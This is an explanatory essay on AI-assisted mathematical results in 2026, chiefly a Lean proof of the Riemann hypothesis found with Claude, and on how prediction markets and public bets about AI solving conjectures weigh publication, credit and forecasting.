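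The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on the line where the real part is ½. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. In a four-page note posted on 20 November, Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

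The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The maintainers of Lean's shared mathematical library certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland, one of the first to test it, compiled and rechecked all 175,187 modules within hours (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

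The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but the proof is far from being a journal article. There was no paper on 22 November, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

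The 5,000-word limit applies to a summary of the main idea, not the proof, so even a proof this long could still meet it. A Lean proof has to build up every known result it needs that the shared library lacks. Claude needed about 14 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans have understood since the 1990s, so a huge file can contain few new ideas. If mathematicians extract a central idea from the Riemann proof, it may well be short.

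The one-year limit could still rule it out. By 1986 mathematicians knew that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a link that can be explained in a page, but Andrew Wiles then needed about eight years to finish the proof. An outline for the Riemann hypothesis that left as much work to do would fail the thought experiment, even if it was brilliant.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for a proof found with AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the conversations are ongoing" (Forshaw 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). In its statement of 4 December, the institute calls the announcement historic but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It says the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed but that the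 principles behind them still hold: a proof must be correct, and mathematicians must broadly accept it because they understand it.

Barnett's market uses the institute's list of problems but not its verdicts, so it can resolve YES before a prize is awarded. The award can take years. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and the award came in 2010, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). Credit matters for both the market and the prize, though. A YES requires an article that stresses Claude's contribution, and one supporting a human claim to the prize would naturally stress the human's.

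### Journals and credit

It is unclear which of these results have been submitted to journals, or whether any journal has accepted one. Even on the strictest reading of the deadline, journals have until about the middle of 2029 to publish the July results. The Riemann proof has the same deadline, but the paper has not been written yet.

Mathematicians may also come to care less about journals. Yang-Hui He thinks that trust is moving from referees to Lean, and he welcomes the change. He edits a relaunched journal called *AI in Mathematics and Theoretical Physics* and expects the geometer Shing-Tung Yau to start another on AI in mathematical research. New journals like these would suit such papers, but a journal normally gets an impact factor only after two or three years of publishing, so an article there might not count in time.

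Journals have generally not accepted AI systems as authors. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many of them follow, advised that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, and that human authors should disclose how they used it. Under that guidance, the Jacobian paper would need a new byline. This change wouldn't affect whether the result meets the market's conditions, since a footnote or an appendix could credit Claude instead.

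Claude (2026), an August paper on the zeros of the zeta function, shows how a paper can give an AI full credit. The AI is the named author, and a note on the first page attributes the argument and its verification to Claude. According to the note, one person posed the problem and guided the work, and two others take responsibility for communicating it. An appendix describes the discovery. The result itself wouldn't count, because it only raises the lower bound on the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the critical line, from 41.6% to 67.2%. A paper in this form about a listed conjecture would easily meet the credit condition, although a NO bettor might cite the word "guided" to dispute that.

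Many authors won't be able to divide the credit so clearly. Epoch AI counts one of its open problems as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relies mainly on what the authors say. One author told Epoch AI that it was "practically impossible" to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning, so the group didn't count that solution as AI's. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five problems in the collection, and humans working with AI had solved another five. If Barnett judged as strictly as Epoch AI does, solutions that humans and AI produced together would probably not qualify.

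| Conjecture | Date (2026) | AI system | List | Journal status | Credit to the AI | Insight condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős #1196 | By September | Not clear | Guy's book unconfirmed | Not known | Not clear | Strong on autonomy, otherwise unclear |
| Unit distance | May | Internal OpenAI model | Probably none | Not known | Explicit in Alon and colleagues | Very likely met |
| Cycle double cover | July | OpenAI's system | Open Problem Garden | Not known | Not clear | Depends on whether one short idea carries the proof |
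| Jacobian, dimension three and above | July | Claude Fable 5, with Alpöge | Open Problem Garden | Not known | Named as joint author | Likely met if a formula counts as an insight |
| Navier–Stokes | September | OpenAI's Astra; He adds an internal Claude model | Clay | Not known | Accounts differ | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Internal Claude models, with Alpöge | Clay | No paper on 22 November | "Working with Claude" | Not met until someone extracts a short main idea |

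## What the market can show in arguments about AI and mathematics

Nobody outside Manifold appears to have cited Barnett's market in an argument about AI. Its 71% price reflects traders' bets on how journals, authors and Barnett would act, as well as on whether AI could solve an important conjecture before 2030, so citing it as a forecast of AI's abilities alone could mislead readers.

### Two chances in one price

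For a YES, an AI has to solve a listed conjecture and a qualifying article has to follow in time. The chance of a YES is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{YES})=P(\text{solved})\times P(\text{qualifying article in time, if solved})$$

Two people could agree with the July 2025 price of 71% for different reasons. One might be 90% sure that an AI would solve a listed conjecture, which implies a 0.71 ÷ 0.90, or 79%, chance of the article if it did. The other might treat the article as a formality and give the AI only a 71% chance. The price doesn't distinguish between these views, but it does set a minimum. Neither chance can exceed 100%, so anyone who accepts the price must put both at 71% or more.

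Changes in the price are just as ambiguous. The fall from 80% to 71% in early 2025 could mean that traders kept the first chance at 90% and cut the second from 89% to 79%, or that they kept the second at 89% and cut the first from 90% to 80%. Only a cut to the first chance would mean they had become more pessimistic about AI.

The trader on Manifold who gave an AI at least a 90% chance of solving a conjecture, but put YES at perhaps only 40%, implied about a 44% chance for the article if a conjecture is solved. Although very optimistic about AI, this trader should still have bet NO at 71%. Van Doorn's market comes closest to pricing only the chance that an AI solves a conjecture, but its list is shorter and harder than Barnett's, so dividing Barnett's price by van Doorn's would not isolate the article's chance.

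AI has now solved at least two conjectures from the Open Problem Garden, so the first chance is practically 100%. Any price since July 2026 mostly measures uncertainty about publication, credit and Barnett's ruling. Having more candidates makes YES more likely. If ten solutions each had an independent 20% chance of qualifying, the chance that at least one did would be $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. But the chances aren't independent, because Barnett rules on all of the solutions. A one-in-four chance that Barnett reads "autonomously" too strictly for any of them to qualify would bring the 89% down to 67%.

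Credit can also depend on matters unrelated to ability. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge on related fluid equations, alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of the Navier–Stokes paper, which would acknowledge that the company's internal model had solved the problem. He also alleges that the head of OpenAI's mathematics team wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. That paper might meet Barnett's credit condition, but one that gave more weight to the two men's earlier work might fail the insight condition, even though the model had done the same mathematics.

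The Riemann proof raises a similar difficulty. Alpöge writes in his note that he started from a simpler "toy" setting, where two quite different ideas worked together, and guided Claude to the analogous situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Its most surprising suggestion was to use a chain of about $\sqrt X$ theta lifts for a sum of length $X$. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A YES bettor would call Claude's suggestion the primary breakthrough, while a NO bettor would give that credit to Alpöge's choice of setting.

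The timing is uncertain too. Alpöge's intuition is that the argument will be "massively simplified, likely immediately". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. If Aaronson is right, this proof could easily miss the deadline.

### Two bets on the same dispute

In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet against Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, on whether AI could write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked three times as much. At those odds, Litt would make money on average if the chance of AI writing such papers by 2030 was below 25%.

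Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in the Manifold market *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The best models had to be able, by March 2030, to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals*, with no detailed guidance on the mathematics and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. They had to be able to do this repeatedly, although a single result on the scale of proving the Riemann hypothesis would also count. Litt was the judge, and no journal had to accept the papers.

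Litt changed his mind quickly. In an interview with Epoch AI in January 2026, he first said he had probably become more confident of winning, then that he would go a little above 25%. A month later, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said he expected to lose. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of AI results on long-standing open problems, and Litt conceded the following week. The *Annals* had not accepted an AI paper by then, but Litt thought papers of that quality would come very soon.

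He gave Be Giant two main reasons. First, in 2025 the models already knew more than any mathematician but seemed to lack other abilities that research needs. They acquired some of these much more easily than he had expected, and could manage without others because they were so strong elsewhere. Second, he had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

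The second reason makes it harder to read the bet as a test of general ability. In a comment on Besiroglu's market, Litt described the bet as a proxy for whether AI has an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. One trader went further and argued that a YES would practically imply a singularity. The *Annals* prints about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI could match its yearly output for $4 million, or produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. The trader guessed that the larger output would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics. But this assumes that the AI can write every kind of paper, since even a hundred times as much work in one small part of mathematics would not replace the rest. By January 2026 Litt had come to think the bet was a very poor proxy. He told Epoch AI that even mathematicians who produce *Annals* papers faster than he does have no absolute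 advantage over him in the areas he knows best.

Traders were slow to react to Litt's change of mind, although this market was much busier than Barnett's, with about Ṁ510,000 traded. Besiroglu's market rose only from 56% in December 2025 to 63% by 19 April 2026, two months after Litt, the judge, had announced that he expected to lose. Litt had also said that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. "Expect to lose" might mean a chance only slightly above 50%, but 63% still looks low.

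The older bet was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records their 2021 disagreement about whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Yudkowsky would not bet on an existing challenge with the same goal because its rules required the AI to be open source. He called that a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could produce a NO even if an AI had the ability. The same complaint applies to Barnett's journal condition.

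Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money, only "1 bit of epistemic credit". The calculation assumes that Christiano's forecast of a gold medal was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%. If it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If it didn't, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, a factor of only 1.1. Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

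After OpenAI's announcement in July 2025, a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had nearly won the bet and cited the Manifold price of 93%. The commenter didn't think the result met the bet's standards yet, so they used the price as evidence of how the question would probably resolve. The question later resolved YES, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. By then, another commenter had "lost track" of the deeper disagreement behind the bet. Christiano had warned from the start that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

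By the same arithmetic, a NO in Barnett's market would have been weak evidence, even before 2026. Suppose an optimist gave AI a 95% chance of solving a listed conjecture, a sceptic gave it 50%, and both gave the article a 60% chance. The optimist's chance of a NO was then 43% and the sceptic's was 70%, so a NO should shift an observer's odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 1.6. Learning that AI had solved none of the conjectures would have shifted them by a factor of 10. A YES shifts the odds towards the optimist by a factor of 1.9, with or without the publication rules.

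### Mathematicians' forecasts

Litt's public forecasts show how fast expectations changed. Two days after OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, Willison (2025) reproduced a comment in which Litt said it was "obviously not" clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon. Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt expected AI to struggle with long contexts, long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards, and a lack of training data, but he added that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear.

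The proof came 16 months later. It addresses the worry about consistency fairly directly, since millions of lines of Lean must fit together without a gap. The final stage was also short. Mowshowitz's summary of the timeline in Alpöge's note runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November.

Litt's forecasts to Epoch AI in January 2026 were more specific and did worse. He gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being proved within ten years. He also predicted that in that time AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously, and that at most one would be solved at all, whether by humans or AI. Two were solved that same year. He could still defend the prediction about AI by pointing to the human guidance behind both results, but his prediction of at most one solution was wrong.

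His reasoning about the mathematics was more accurate. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which replaces the whole numbers with a simpler system. Litt expected a proof of the original to imitate André Weil's proof of that version, if someone could make its steps work for whole numbers. Alpöge calls the new argument a descendant of Stepanov's, which is a different proof of the finite-field result. Litt identified the right general area but didn't expect AI to find the missing steps, because he thought the tasks it could help with were not the ones holding mathematicians back.

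By September 2026, Litt had changed his mind. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) wrote that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions and that he expected the trend to continue for another year, though that was hard to imagine. The Riemann proof came ten weeks later. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the preceding six months, more than from 1992 through 2025.

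Traders in Barnett's market had given AI better odds than Litt did, but on a much easier question. It required only one success among hundreds of problems, many of them obscure. AI can succeed on such a long list by finding the few problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, regards the Riemann hypothesis as stronger evidence because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

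### Solving problems and building theories

Barnett's companion market on Manifold, *Will AIs be widely recognized as having developed a new, innovative, foundational*, asked whether AI would develop a major mathematical theory before 2030. A theory here means a framework of definitions, results and methods that others can build on, such as group theory or topology. An AI has to come up with the main concepts itself, and the theory must help to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

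The market on an important theory stood at 29% on 9 January 2025, eight days before Barnett's main market stood at 80%. Traders clearly thought that a theory was harder, but the gap also reflects even stricter criteria. The work has to appear in three highly respected journals and collect at least 500 citations before 2030. More than ten mathematicians must vouch for it, including two living Fields medallists. Citations accumulate slowly in mathematics, so the market would almost certainly resolve NO even if an AI founded an important theory in 2028.

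In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes his second-best theorem as shockingly easy to prove. He says the proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. A contest to prove the theorem would reward those few pages, but finding the right preliminaries was the harder creative work. Bessis shares the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, "not theorems, by themselves".

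Several people doubted in the summer of 2026 that AI had got that far. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called July's Jacobian counterexample amazing. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, it was the first AI solution to a problem that Gowers already knew about despite working in a different field. But he pointed out that a counterexample is not a grand theory. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, argued in August that the models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, discussed the models' continuing trouble building theories and finding the right questions.

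Litt had told Epoch AI that an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, or a new technique would change his mind. He thought humans had an advantage because they "make friends" with an unfamiliar object, working through examples until they develop intuitions about it. A model could read a paper about the object but would need retraining to develop such intuitions.

The case that AI has begun to do more than solve problems rests mainly on the Riemann proof. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude's long chain of theta lifts is a new technique of the kind Litt was waiting for, and the argument brings together an "astounding amount of mathematics". djbinder also found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI says its disproof of the unit distance conjecture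 has already inspired further work.

AI has therefore probably begun to invent methods. A theory must also have concepts that other people can use on new problems, and nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains any such concepts. Alpöge intends to write the argument up properly. Only then could other mathematicians start to produce the 500 citations that Barnett's companion market requires before 2030.
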